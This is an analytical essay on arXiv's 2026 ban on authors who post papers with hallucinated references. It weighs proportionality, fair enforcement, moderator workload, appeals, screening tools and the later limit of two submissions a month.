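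In practice, retractions do punish authors. India's leading research agency, the Anusandhan National Research Foundation, will soon require grant applicants to declare any retractions from the past five years and the reasons for them. A retraction, which Sanders regards as a mere correction, could hurt an Indian researcher's chances of funding for much longer than arXiv's one-year ban would last. Achal Agrawal, who lobbied for the requirement, acknowledged that it might sometimes count against applicants unfairly, but he considered such measures necessary until institutions stop "rewarding quantity".

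Sholto David worried about sanctions "catching out people in a way that seems unfair, especially to students". He meant penalties for research misconduct in general, including watch lists for researchers with retractions, and he thought arXiv's ban reasonable at first sight. But his worry applies to the ban too, because a student loses a larger share of a career to it than a professor does and takes longer to produce three accepted papers.

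David also complained that people with long records of manipulating data can keep producing bad science. If a university takes no action against a biologist who has altered images in several papers, it is odd for a student to lose a year of preprints over one reference. But that is mostly a reason to deal with the biologist, and arXiv has no power over universities.

### What conferences have done

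Conferences have dealt with the same fault, but have mostly penalised papers instead of people. The organisers of ACL 2026 found invented references while checking the final versions of accepted papers, when some authors might already have made travel plans. The programme chairs expressed "sincere regret" but rejected more than 100 papers. According to a later update, the affected papers must go through the normal resubmission process, so authors could submit them again but couldn't keep their place by deleting the false references.

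This is a fair comparison in that the organisers had people confirm each invented reference and penalised all of a paper's authors. They didn't bar anyone from submitting other work, so their penalty looks much lighter than arXiv's, but it may have been heavier for some authors. Places at leading conferences are scarce, and a student about to apply for jobs might well prefer a year without arXiv to losing an acceptance.

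NeurIPS was more hesitant. An independent analysis found invented references in at least 53 papers accepted for its 2025 conference, according to Jessica Hullman. She judged from the board's statement that its leaders were unsure what to do about them. ICLR, another machine learning conference, treats hallucinated references as a breach of its code of ethics and has been rejecting papers that contain them without full review.

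The nearest equivalent to arXiv's ban is at EMNLP, a major conference on language processing. GPTZero, which sells AI-detection software, announced that its program would check every reference in every submission and that senior programme committee members would review anything it flagged. A paper with any unverifiable reference may be rejected, and all its authors may be ineligible to submit to EMNLP in 2026 and 2027.

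As written, EMNLP's rule has a lower threshold than arXiv's, because a reference can be unverifiable without being invented. It also penalizes every author, and a single paper can be enough. Yet the exclusion applies to only one of several annual conferences, and GPTZero mentions no further condition after it ends. A language-processing researcher can send the paper to ACL instead, but has no equally well-read alternative to arXiv. Still, the EMNLP rule shows that arXiv isn't alone in thinking that one invented reference can justify excluding every author for a year or more.

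### Journals and courts

After the British Educational Research Association (BERA) removed 19 papers from its journals in May 2026, Vainker urged it to retract more. Like ACL's rejections, the removals affected particular papers and didn't stop their authors from submitting others. But a journal, unlike arXiv, endorses an article by publishing it after peer review, so it has a duty to withdraw that endorsement when the article turns out to be unreliable.

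BERA's case also involves more than bad references. Vainker believed that AI had done much of the thinking in the papers he complained about, and BERA doesn't accept that AI can produce an original submission without substantial human contribution. The 19 removals are therefore weak evidence of what a journal would do about one invented reference in an otherwise sound paper. BERA told Grove that editors may reject a new submission or ask the author for corrections, depending on how severe the errors are and where they appear.

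Courts punish people directly, as arXiv does. Grove mentions that a major appeals court suspended two American lawyers from practising before it for six months because they had repeatedly filed briefs citing cases that don't exist. Like authors banned by arXiv, they lost access to one institution for a limited time, and for a similar fault. arXiv's penalty looks severe by comparison, since it bans authors for a full year after a first offence.

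The length of the suspension is a poor measure of its severity, however, because a suspended lawyer can't represent clients in that court and may lose income, while a researcher banned from arXiv keeps their job and can publish elsewhere. Lawyers also owe duties to their clients and to the court, and an invented precedent could affect how judges decide a case. The comparison is more useful when considering repeated errors. This suspension followed repeated filings, even though a false citation in court can immediately harm a client.

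### Grading the penalty

arXiv could grade its penalty by the kind of evidence. Ambrogioni had a good case about stray chatbot remarks that affect no result. It would be reasonable to require a correction and issue a warning for those, and to keep the ban for made-up data.

The penalty could also depend on the number of invented references. Most of the affected papers in Topaz and colleagues' audit had only one or two. If a first offence with that many led only to a warning, most people who introduced them accidentally with a formatting tool would avoid a ban, and a ban for a dozen would still cover the worst papers. But authors could learn the threshold and delete just enough false references to stay below it, and moderators would have to count accurately.

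Sigurðsson said that the reason for a suspension affects whether an author has to meet the peer-review condition, which suggests that arXiv already adjusts the last part of the penalty to the offense. arXiv hasn't published which reasons trigger the condition. An author whose paper still contains a chatbot's offer to revise a summary therefore can't tell whether to expect just a one-year suspension or several more years of posting only accepted papers after it.

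## Whether the rule can be enforced fairly and at scale

Even a penalty of the right size would be unfair if arXiv imposed it only on people the moderators don't know. Justin Angel predicted that this would happen and that the ban would become "a tool of silencing unconnected individuals". Reese Richardson worried that there would be more cases than arXiv could judge. Both problems depend on how arXiv gets from a first suspicion to a ban, which it has only partly explained.

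### From suspicion to ban

According to CERN Courier, arXiv finds suspect papers with a detection algorithm, and readers can file a Code of Conduct complaint about any it misses. In his reply to Angel, Dietterich called it "a standard LLM detection algorithm". Such programs usually estimate whether an AI model wrote a text. arXiv allows AI-written text, so a positive result is only a reason to look for signs that nobody checked it.

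The outcome of a complaint may depend on the channel used to file it. Tuğrulcan Elmas wrote under the thread that a complaint some months earlier about an AI paper with hallucinated references had received a "brilliant" response, evidently meaning a useless one. Dietterich asked whether Elmas had filed a Code of Conduct complaint.

Dietterich told 404 Media by email that a moderator must document the problem and the section chair must confirm it before arXiv imposes the penalty, according to Slashdot's (2026) summary of the story.

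The algorithm can't ban anyone by itself, and the chair's check protects authors from a mistaken or hostile moderator. But the check doesn't correct for a lenient moderator, because the chair presumably sees only the cases that moderators choose to document.

### What happens on appeal

arXiv has said little about appealing these bans except that appeals are possible and, as Dietterich told Nature, that moderators will consider them. The details of the appeals process come from a general help page, *Appealing a moderation decision*, which covers papers that arXiv has declined or moved to another category but doesn't mention bans.

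To appeal under the general procedure, an author writes to arXiv's support portal explaining why the moderators should reconsider. An appellate moderator reviews the appeal, the earlier correspondence and the original decision, usually within two weeks. If the appeal fails, arXiv gives no detailed feedback and allows no further appeal. In unusual cases the author can write to the section chair, who is "highly unlikely" to overrule a moderator on a paper's content but will review procedural issues.

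This procedure would suit bans badly. The section chair has already confirmed the ban, so the author's final appeal would go to the person who approved it. The lack of feedback would also do more harm than it does when arXiv declines a paper. An author can post a declined paper elsewhere without knowing exactly why it was declined, but an author appealing a ban needs to know which reference the moderators couldn't find and where they looked. The historian who cited a Japanese monograph could prove it exists with a photograph of the title page, but only if somebody told her that the monograph was the problem.

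arXiv may well tell banned authors this, since the moderator has to write the evidence down anyway. It hasn't publicly promised to, and it hasn't explained whether the ban applies while an appeal is pending or whether each co-author can appeal separately.

### Who gets flagged

Minas Karamanis, in a comment on the blog 4 gravitons, accepted that authors are responsible for their references and called hallucinated citations "a clear-cut case", but worried that "other signs of careless AI use" was vague enough for arXiv to apply selectively. AI detectors often flag non-native speakers of English and people who write formally, and junior researchers without institutional backing are the least able to contest a mistake. Karamanis expected that, without anyone intending it, a well-known professor who submitted something sloppy would get "an email and a second chance", while a postdoc from a less-connected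 institution would get a year's ban.

The blogger replied that arXiv wouldn't police style, only blatant signs such as leftover meta-comments, but agreed that enforcement wouldn't be uniform. The vague phrase that troubled Karamanis came from the blogger's summary, and Dietterich's examples were much narrower. Another commenter ran Karamanis's comment through Pangram, an AI detector, which rated it 100% AI-generated. The commenter observed that if the rating was wrong, it illustrated Karamanis's point.

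Dietterich agreed with Angel that there could be biases in arXiv's "pipeline" and added that moderators might be biased too. He said arXiv would love to work with researchers to study the bias and effectiveness of its operations.

Checking whether a cited work exists should protect people who fear that arXiv will ban them for writing like a chatbot, because the result doesn't depend on the author's English or on what made the moderator suspicious. A false alarm from a detector may delay a paper, but it shouldn't lead to a ban if moderators keep to their threshold.

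Programs that check references make mistakes too, and these also affect some authors more than others. The first automatic search by Yin and colleagues failed to match 4.9% of references. If arXiv's references failed at that rate, more than nine in ten of the failures would be false alarms, because the team put the share of hallucinated references on arXiv at 0.39% in August 2025. To limit false alarms from non-English sources, Yin and colleagues left out venues that had rarely appeared before 2023. A moderator can't leave out a non-English reference and has to search for it in a language they may not read.

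The same method can't check references that give no title, which made up 18.2% of the total. Some fields customarily omit titles, so a program of this kind would check their references less thoroughly than those of computer scientists, who normally include titles.

### Uneven bans that are all deserved

Moderators already examine some authors more closely than others. Sigurðsson told CERN Courier (*At the bend in the curve*, 2026) that an established author's next paper "usually passes unless something raises a concern", while new authors "get a closer look". He said the moderator usually glances at the title and abstract and often knows the people involved. First-time posters also need an endorsement from an established author, according to TechCrunch's report on the ban (Ha, 2026).

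Sigurðsson was describing moderation in general, not the search for AI errors. This approach is a sensible use of scarce time, but it could produce much of the inequality Angel predicted even if everyone followed the rules.

Suppose that established authors and newcomers each submit 1,000 papers, and that 20 papers in each group contain an invented reference. Moderators check 100 of the established authors' papers and 500 of the newcomers', and find every invented reference in them. If the offending papers are spread evenly, arXiv will catch two from established authors and ten from newcomers. All twelve papers cite works that don't exist, so no appeal should succeed. Yet a newcomer who cites such a work is five times as likely to be caught as an established author.

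Some extra scrutiny of newcomers may be justified, since Yin and colleagues found that inexperienced authors cite more invented works. Suppose 40 of the newcomers' papers are bad instead of 20. Equal screening would catch twice as many newcomers as established authors, which would not be biased, but the unequal screening in the example would catch ten times as many.

To judge whether arXiv is fair, researchers would therefore need to know how many offending papers each group submitted, as well as which authors were banned. They could estimate the number of offending papers by checking a random sample of submissions, including papers that no algorithm or moderator had flagged. arXiv has already shared some of the necessary data. Yin and colleagues had a set of rejected submissions and retrieved the country in which each submitter of an accepted paper had registered. Researchers could use similar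 records to test whether moderators treat equally bad papers alike.

A newcomer's ban isn't undeserved just because others escaped. But if established authors run almost no risk, the rule gives them little reason to check their references, and the bans fall mostly on students and other early-career researchers, whom a year without arXiv would hurt most.

Bias can enter again after a moderator has found an invented reference. A fixed penalty helps, because the professor in Karamanis's example gets the same one-year penalty as the postdoc. The discretion that Sigurðsson described over the peer-review condition lets arXiv be more lenient with people who made an honest mistake, but also with people it knows. Moderators could reduce this danger by sending the evidence to the section chair without the authors' names, which aren't needed to check whether a cited work exists.

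### Richardson's dilemma

In comments to Times Higher Education, Richardson asked whether arXiv planned to issue bans over all the thousands of offending manuscripts it could expect each year. Staff would have to judge each case and answer the appeals, which he imagined would be "quite onerous" even if arXiv pursued only a small fraction of the cases. Selective enforcement would save work, but if the risk of punishment is too low, authors have little incentive to verify their references.

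Published figures allow a rough estimate of the caseload. arXiv received 42,152 submissions in October 2026, according to Times Higher Education. The share with an invented reference is much less certain. A reasonable low estimate is one in 277, the Lancet audit's rate for biomedical papers in early 2026, and the 1.07% in *GhostCite* can serve as a middle one. The high estimate comes from Yin and colleagues, who report that the share of arXiv papers in which up to a tenth of the references matched no known work rose by 3.6 percentage points.

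Suppose, for illustration, that a moderator needs half an hour to document a case and a section chair needs ten minutes to confirm it.

| Share of papers with an invented reference | Cases a month | Moderators' hours | Section chairs' hours |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.36% (low) | about 150 | 75 | 25 |
| 1.07% (middle) | about 450 | 225 | 75 |
| 3.6% (high) | about 1,500 | 750 | 250 |

These rates come from different years and fields, and mostly from papers that had already been screened in some way. Rejected manuscripts contain more invented references, so the rate among submissions could be higher.

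arXiv has nearly 300 volunteer moderators, according to the Chinese news outlet 澎湃新闻 (2026) in a summary of a Nature report. Divided equally among them, even the high figure would mean only two and a half extra hours a month each. But they already deal with about 1,000 papers a day, and nearly 4,000 were waiting to appear when the report came out in October. The work wouldn't divide equally either. About half of arXiv's papers are in computer science, where Dietterich says AI slop is most common. At the high figure, confirming that section's cases would take its chair at least 125 hours a month, which is most of a full-time job.

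Appeals would add fewer cases, though each might take longer. According to Boboris, submissions generated almost 9,000 support tickets in September 2026. If a third of the cases in the middle estimate led to an appeal, that would add 150 tickets, or less than 2%.

Finding the cases would be harder than judging them. The arXiv papers in Yin and colleagues' audit had about 30 references each, so October's submissions probably contained well over a million references. If an automatic search failed to find 4.9% of them, about 60,000 would need a second check. Yin and colleagues used an AI model to remove non-academic sources and correct badly extracted titles. This reduced the failures to 1.54%, which would be about 19,000 references a month at arXiv's present size. Searching Google Scholar cleared some of the remaining failures, but a person would still have to confirm the rest before arXiv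 could call the evidence incontrovertible.

Richardson is right, then, that arXiv can't punish every case with its present staff and methods.

### How many bans would deter

Whether a few bans would deter authors depends on how much they would lose from a ban. The expected loss from an offence is the chance of a ban multiplied by the loss the ban would cause. If a year without arXiv would be as bad for a researcher as losing 500 hours of work, the expected loss from submitting an offending paper is five hours when one such paper in 100 leads to a ban, and 100 hours when one in five does.

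But an author who decides not to check a reference list doesn't know whether it contains an invented work. Suppose one unchecked list in 20 does. The expected cost of not checking is then

(1/20) × *p* × 500 hours,

where *p* is the chance that arXiv bans the authors of an offending paper. At a *p* of 1% this comes to 15 minutes, and at 20% it comes to five hours. If checking the list takes half an hour, a purely self-interested author will do it once *p* is above 2%. In the middle estimate of 450 cases a month, arXiv would have to act on only about nine.

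The numbers are invented, but they show why Richardson's second point may be too pessimistic about ordinary researchers. Checking takes little time compared with what they would lose without arXiv, so even a small risk of a ban can make checking worthwhile. The same risk gives someone who hardly needs arXiv little reason to check. If a ban would set that person back only five hours, skipping the check would lose them just 15 minutes on average, even if every invented reference led to a ban.

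Authors also have to believe that they risk a ban. Coverage of arXiv's announcement probably made a ban seem more likely. That effect may fade if researchers keep seeing invented references on arXiv and never hear of anyone being banned.

If arXiv can handle only a small number of cases, how it chooses them will affect who gets banned. The easiest way is to look for invented references in papers that moderators are already examining closely, but that would concentrate the bans on newcomers, as in the example above. Checking a random sample of all submissions would take more work for each case found, since most of the papers would be clean. But a famous professor would then face the same chance of a check as a first-year student, and arXiv would learn how common the problem is in each group.

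### Abalkina's reply

Anna Abalkina was less worried about the difficulty of enforcement. "We have a lot of rules but not so many enforcement mechanisms," she told Times Higher Education. She thought the ban was aimed mainly at paper mills and that legitimate authors could appeal.

If arXiv concentrates on paper mills, it will have fewer cases, and most of them should be flagrant. It could reasonably handle a manuscript with a dozen invented references before one with a single bad entry. Enforcement would then be selective, but based on the seriousness of the fault rather than on who the authors are.

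One hallucinated reference is enough to trigger the rule as Dietterich announced it. Most affected papers have only a few such references. In Yin and colleagues' audit, the share of arXiv papers in which at least half the references matched no known work rose by only about 0.1 percentage points. A rule that covers all the affected papers will reach many people who have never dealt with a paper mill, whatever arXiv intended.

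Brian Nosek, who directs the Center for Open Science, told Nature that he had "informal evidence" that a small number of people produce much of the AI slop. Yin and colleagues' finding is compatible with this because it concerns how invented references are spread across papers, not people. The same few authors could be producing many papers with one or two invented references each. If so, each ban would stop several bad papers, and arXiv would need fewer bans than there are cases.

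The right to appeal is a weaker part of Abalkina's answer. It should help authors whose references are real, but not newcomers whom moderators rightly catch while overlooking established colleagues who made similar errors. Appeals also take up arXiv's time, and Richardson had already counted them as part of the burden.

### Screening tools that soon go out of date

Better software could help arXiv handle more cases. Natalie Khalil, of Reviewer 3, has argued that preprint servers should expand their capacity for checking, for instance with tools that verify references, examine a paper's metadata and test whether its code is reproducible, according to 澎湃新闻. Dietterich said in the same report that arXiv was testing some LLM-based moderation techniques, but that they were still far from use.

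Sigurðsson told CERN Courier in July that the delay was not due to a shortage of possible tools, but to the difficulty of testing them and building them into a system that arXiv can rely on every day. The possible tools also have a "short useful lifetime", because AI tools change and users react to whatever arXiv does. A program that takes months to test may therefore be out of date soon after arXiv starts using it.

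This is a bigger problem for software that judges whether a text sounds like AI than for software that looks up references, because newer models may write differently, but checking whether a cited work exists doesn't depend on writing style. Reference checking is also closer to what the ban is meant to punish, and it would make arXiv less dependent on the kind of detector that worried Karamanis. A person would still have to deal with false alarms and obscure sources.

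In the meantime, people have to do more of the work. Sigurðsson said that cases held back for review put "a major strain" on staff and volunteers. According to CERN Courier, the number of these cases has risen even faster than arXiv's rejection rate. Moderators under this pressure are more likely to take shortcuts, and one of the easiest is to go by whether they recognise an author's name.

### How many bans so far

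arXiv appears to have published no figures for bans or appeals under the rule as of early December 2026. Nature's report in May gave none, and neither did CERN Courier's in July. 澎湃新闻 wrote in October that arXiv had banned a group of authors over hallucinated references in May, but it gave no number, and the sentence may only be a loose description of Dietterich's announcement.

Without figures, nobody outside arXiv can tell whether Angel's prediction has come true, or whether Richardson was right that there would be too many cases to handle. Authors can't estimate their risk either. arXiv may have a reason not to publish the figures, because if it has banned only a handful of people, saying so would weaken the deterrent.

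arXiv could publish yearly totals of cases, bans, appeals and successful appeals without naming anyone. A breakdown by field and by authors' number of earlier papers would be more useful for detecting bias. In small fields, arXiv would have to combine categories because a single ban could be easy to trace to a person.

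## Whether a preprint server should police papers

Neal Amin calls the ban gatekeeping, and Luis Pedro Coelho objects to a preprint server that sends people to peer review first. Both complaints are about what arXiv is for, so they would presumably remain even if arXiv had all the moderators it needed and treated every author alike.

### Hosting, filtering and judging

A preprint server can host papers by storing them, dating them and making them free to read. It can keep out spam, meaning papers that aren't a serious attempt at research or that their authors wouldn't stand behind. It can also judge quality, as journals do, by deciding whether a serious paper is original, correct or important.

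The blogger behind 4 gravitons defended the ban as a way to keep out spam, writing that arXiv doesn't exist to judge the value of papers but has to limit spam and irrelevant material to be useful to scientists. The blogger also wrote that people shouldn't post a paper whose content they don't endorse. This describes the ban fairly well, because a moderator has to decide whether the authors checked what they submitted and doesn't need to judge the theorem or the experiment.

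Vitomir Kovanovic complained in ScienceAlert that arXiv has no equivalent ban for promoting discredited theories, using poor evidence or arguing illogically. But his complaint supports the blogger's view, because those faults would be the obvious ones to start with if arXiv were using bans to enforce quality.

Still, a ban does more than a spam filter. arXiv can decline a bad paper, but a ban also keeps out the authors' next papers, which may be good. The peer-review condition goes further by making quality a requirement for posting, although arXiv leaves the judging to a journal or conference.

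arXiv doesn't stick strictly to hosting and filtering anyway. Its policy lets moderators decline papers that lack originality, novelty or significance, and even papers that a journal has already accepted. But moderators have little time for such judgements. Singh describes them skimming ten to fifteen abstracts a day, and Ginsparg warned that an LLM-written paper can look reasonable until somebody tries to follow its logic.

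Most of a referee's work is following a paper's logic, and Singh thinks arXiv is the wrong place for that. Moderators don't have to understand a paper's argument to identify an invented reference, which is enough to show that nobody checked the paper. In that respect, the ban may help arXiv avoid becoming a journal.

### Gatekeeping and the idea of a preprint

Wilkins quoted only one remark from Amin, and it doesn't explain what he feared arXiv would keep out. If he meant unpopular ideas, the ban is a poor example, because a paper can contradict everyone in its field without breaking any rule if its authors have checked it. If he meant people, he has a better case, because the ban excludes researchers and the peer-review condition then makes their access to arXiv depend on journal editors and referees, the gatekeepers whom preprints let authors bypass.

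Coelho wrote that the condition "contradicts the whole concept of the preprint". He is right about the people it covers, but it applies only to some authors after a ban, and usually not permanently. His objection would be very strong if arXiv imposed the condition on everyone.

The condition also has a sensible purpose, which is to have somebody else vouch for the next few papers by authors who have plainly failed to take the care that readers of an unreviewed paper rely on. But a journal is a slow and expensive way to get that assurance. If the original fault was one invented reference, a moderator could check the reference lists of the author's next three preprints in less time than a referee needs to read one of the papers.

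Reese Richardson told Times Higher Education that arXiv is "in a tricky situation", because its stated mission is to share research quickly and freely, not to check it. He has also observed that a paper on arXiv can confer status. That status gives arXiv a reason to police papers that it wouldn't have if it were only a storage site. If hiring committees and other researchers take an arXiv paper as a sign of competence, careless authors benefit from a reputation that careful ones built, and every bad paper makes that sign less reliable.

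But the same observation makes exclusion more serious, because an institution that affects careers can do more harm by turning people away than a storage site can. It therefore owes them clear rules, reasons and a proper appeal. Richardson left the matter open, calling preprint platforms "an ongoing experiment" and expecting the debate over how much they should verify to continue.

### Posting somewhere else

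Natalie Khalil objected that banned researchers will take their work elsewhere. Dietterich told Nature that this "is not a justification for allowing them to post it on arXiv", and that platforms need to work together to remove faulty references and other questionable AI output.

His first point is sound. arXiv can refuse bad papers even if readers can find them elsewhere. Khalil's objection would defeat the ban only if the ban were meant to clean up the whole scientific literature, and arXiv can do some good by protecting its own readers. The threat of a ban can also make authors more careful before anyone is banned.

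Servers could share their software for checking references without much harm, but if they also shared lists of banned authors, a mistake by one arXiv moderator could shut a researcher out everywhere. The reassurance that a banned researcher can post elsewhere would then no longer be true. Dietterich didn't propose such lists, but Amin's worry would deserve much more weight if somebody did.

If a preprint server leaves the checking to readers, they can lose far more time than the authors save. Suppose a research team saves half an hour by not checking its references, and a hundred readers then spend ten minutes each looking for a work that doesn't exist. Together, the readers lose nearly seventeen hours. Tay points out that a researcher may also rely on a paper in good faith and later see it corrected or retracted because its references were fake.

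Some researchers may leave arXiv without being banned. Papailiopoulos (2026), a machine learning researcher, wrote on X that he had started putting papers on the code-sharing site GitHub. He liked that there was "no gatekeeping", that the paper went up immediately and that one link led to both paper and code. This made him wonder what value arXiv had.

Papailiopoulos's post doesn't mention the ban and probably wasn't a response to it. The post appears in a digest for 14 May, the day Dietterich announced the ban, but the digest uses Universal Time, and 404 Media reported that Dietterich posted late that evening. Papailiopoulos seems to have been dissatisfied with arXiv before the ban.

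GitHub hosts papers well, but they don't appear in the daily listings that researchers in a subject read, and the repository's owner can change or delete them. An established researcher with a large following can still find readers by announcing a paper on X, but a first-year student usually can't. The people who can most easily do without arXiv are therefore those with the least to fear from its moderators, and if many researchers left, the newcomers who depend on it would be left behind.

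### Linking citations to real works

The blogger at 4 gravitons approved of the ban but found it a little silly that arXiv needed one. Most arXiv users write in LaTeX, a typesetting language with commands much like those in a computer program, so the blogger saw no good reason why arXiv couldn't automatically link their citations to real papers.

Automatic links would stop references to wholly invented titles. If arXiv also generated each printed entry from the linked record, authors would not copy the details themselves, so they could not attach false names to a real title.

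The blogger would make exceptions for "special" citations, such as unpublished manuscripts, and a careless author or a chatbot could put an invented work in that category. Books and papers that no database lists would need exceptions too. A link also can't show that a source supports the sentence citing it. Minas Karamanis commented under the same post that many acquaintances already write their papers directly with Claude Code, an AI agent. An agent that gets an error message may well replace the invented reference with any real paper that clears the error, which would result in a miscitation.

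Authors might not use it either. Sylvain Ribault, another commenter, pointed out that Wikipedia already has a similar system, Cite Q, which draws citations from a shared database. Most editors don't use it, because typing a reference is easier than creating a database entry for a work that doesn't have one. arXiv could make linking compulsory, but then somebody would have to create the missing entries. The blogger admitted to being naive about this, since clear rules usually turn out more contentious than one expects.

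### Checking references at submission

Kovanovic's proposal to have AI systems check references would require less change. arXiv could run the check when an author uploads a paper and show the author the results before a moderator sees anything.

Authors could deal with the false alarms more easily than moderators could. An automatic search might fail to find about 60,000 references a month, which would swamp the moderators but averages between one and two per paper across October's submissions. Authors should have the sources to hand and could clear most of these in minutes.

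Such a check would catch most wholly invented titles but, judging by İlter's results, few false authors attached to real titles. It would also miss miscitations, although some newer tools check for those. Tay describes one, SemanticCite, that reads the full text of a cited work and rates a claim as supported, partially supported, unsupported or uncertain. Tay cautions that no such method is foolproof.

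Careless authors could still delete whatever the program flagged, but a warning would make the ban fairer. Authors whose formatting tool had added a false entry would get a chance to remove it. If an author ignored a specific warning about a work that doesn't exist, arXiv would have much better evidence that the author didn't check. Of the preventive proposals, this one would bring the most benefit for the least work, although Steinn Sigurðsson's remarks to CERN Courier suggest that arXiv would find even a simple tool laborious to test and maintain.

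### Asking every co-author to confirm

Felipe Herrera's confirmation step would mainly catch names that a submitter had added without consent. It wouldn't detect invented references. A guest post on The Scholarly Kitchen (2026), a blog about academic publishing, explains that existing signed declarations don't handle invented references well, because an author who hasn't noticed one will honestly declare that the paper is in order.

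More specific wording might help. It is easy to click "I agree to be an author" without checking anything, but "I have opened the final reference list, or I know which of us checked it" would prompt at least some people to look or ask. The same guest post argues that small obstacles can act as an ethical check. Hiring a paper mill takes several deliberate steps, including finding a seller and paying, while a chatbot's invented reference can get into a paper without anyone deciding to do wrong. A pointed question before submission would restore one deliberate step. It would also make somebody open the file, where they could easily notice a leftover chatbot remark.

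None of these measures would reliably catch made-up numbers in a table, the most serious of Dietterich's examples. Avasthi (2026), a biologist who campaigns for open science, has proposed that authors link their claims to raw data, code and a record of what AI tools did, and that arXiv pass such papers quickly and examine the others more closely. A table of placeholder values would have no data behind it. The proposal wouldn't work for a proof in pure mathematics, which has no raw data, and some medical data has to stay confidential. Avasthi thinks this material is hard to fake convincingly at scale, but that may not last, because an AI agent that can write a paper's code can also generate a plausible dataset.

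### The limit of two papers a month

arXiv's next big measure neither prevented invented references nor punished them. From 1 October 2026 it limited each submitter, in every subject, to two new papers per calendar month and three active submissions at a time. The blogger telescoper couldn't tell whether this covered new versions of old papers. They have a separate limit, of one a week after the fifth version.

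Boboris said that before AI there was a practical limit to how fast anyone could produce independent papers, and moderators restrained the few people who far exceeded it. Now nobody knows what a normal rate is. arXiv described the policy as a stopgap while it decides what to expect of authors who use advanced AI tools and improves its moderation.

In 404 Media's coverage of the limit, Gault (2026) reported that Dietterich blamed "a relatively small proportion of authors" who submit many low-quality papers and take up so much of the moderators' time that other people's work can wait for days or weeks. arXiv also complained of narrow, thin papers and of "salami papers", in which researchers split one study into several articles. The May ban would do nothing about any of these papers if their references were flawless.

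The science journalist Cutts (2026), in *Publishing a paper a week is a bad thing, actually*, was sympathetic to arXiv's limit. She compared it to Slowly, a pen-pal app that delays each message as if it were travelling by post, which had made her think harder about what she wrote. She argued that publishing more papers is different from making more scientific progress. She noted that several journals and conferences now have similar limits, and that the Center for Open Science had stopped taking submissions to its general preprint server in August 2025. telescoper thought the reason for arXiv's limit was obvious and called the growth in submissions "uncontrolled and alarming".

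Avasthi strongly opposed the limit of two submissions a month. She argued that arXiv was restricting science to the pace of its volunteers when it should have been building better tools, and that researchers who work fastest with AI would reach the limit first. She also objected that rejected papers count towards the limit, so a moderator's judgement can use up half an author's monthly allowance.

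### Old objections, new rule

In October, critics of the limit repeated several complaints that had been made about the ban. Avasthi partly repeated Amin's and supplied the reasoning he had left out. arXiv's guidance on the limit asks for work that is "complete, polished, and ready to be shared", and she replied that deciding when work is ready is a journal's job. She values preprints because they let authors share a negative result or a half-finished analysis that others might build on. This is a better argument about gatekeeping than any made against the ban, since the limit discourages honest, careful papers merely for being small.

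Each of arXiv's restrictions was broader than the last, which also gives Amin some support. arXiv first restricted review articles and position papers in computer science. In January 2026 it began requiring newcomers to get an endorsement from an existing author, where an academic email address had previously been enough. The ban in May covered anyone who submitted unchecked AI output, and the October limit covers everyone. But rising submissions explain this pattern better than a desire for control does, and arXiv would probably have introduced the limit without the ban.

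The complaint that arXiv punishes blameless people recurred in a different form. Avasthi mentioned a laboratory with three papers to post after two years of work, and a student posting thesis chapters. A colleague can upload the laboratory's third paper, but the student, as sole author, has to wait until the next month. The wait is much milder than a ban, but the student has done nothing wrong.

Avasthi observed that paper mills, like honest co-authors, can rotate submitters to stay within the limit. A mill with ten customers could post twenty papers a month without breaking it.

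Justin Angel's worry about favouritism mostly doesn't apply. Moderators used to decide whom to slow down, but now a famous professor is allowed the same two submissions as a student. To treat authors equally, arXiv gave up trying to distinguish good ones from bad ones. Avasthi would rather it target the small share of authors who cause the trouble. That would require arXiv to identify them, prove what they did and hear their appeals, which critics of the May rule doubted it could do fairly.

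### The October total

arXiv received a record 42,152 submissions in October, 4.4% more than in September, according to Times Higher Education's report on the limit's first month. Some prolific authors told the magazine that there were good explanations for their output.

The increase doesn't show that the limit failed. Most researchers never post three papers in a month, so the limit can directly affect only a small group. If 1,000 people had each been submitting five papers a month, cutting them to two would remove 3,000 papers a month. Submissions first passed 30,000 a month in March and exceeded 40,000 by September, a rise of roughly 1,700 a month. Ordinary growth would therefore cancel the reduction in about two months. The limit was meant to save moderators' time, so a better test would be how long papers wait before they appear.

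AI doesn't account for all the growth, either. The economist who blogs as paulgp notes that the number of papers was rising almost everywhere long before ChatGPT, and recommends looking at changes in the growth rate. By Boboris's figures, arXiv's September total grew by about 10% a year between 2016 and 2024 and by about 40% a year after that. But paulgp found no acceleration in machine learning, where growth stayed at 18% a year.

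The totals are even less useful for judging the May rule. The rule requires authors to check their papers but doesn't limit how many they write. If it worked perfectly, a researcher afraid of a ban would correct the reference list and submit the same paper, and the monthly total wouldn't change. The total could also fall while invented references became more common, if careful authors moved to GitHub and careless ones stayed.

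arXiv's count doesn't distinguish faulty papers from sound ones. It may not even include the papers that moderators turn away. In March 2026 the total on *Monthly Submissions* matched the number of articles available on the site, apart from 2,431 that arXiv had brought in from elsewhere, which suggests that the count leaves out rejected manuscripts.

To find out whether the rule worked, researchers would have to check random samples of submissions from before and after May using the same method, and compare the change with that on a server without such a ban. Yin and colleagues' data on invented references ended in August 2025 and the Lancet audit's in February 2026, both before the rule. A new audit would have only four and a half months to examine, from mid-May to the end of September, before the October limit changed who was submitting and how often. During those months, authors were also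 moving to newer AI models, which may invent fewer references regardless of the rule.
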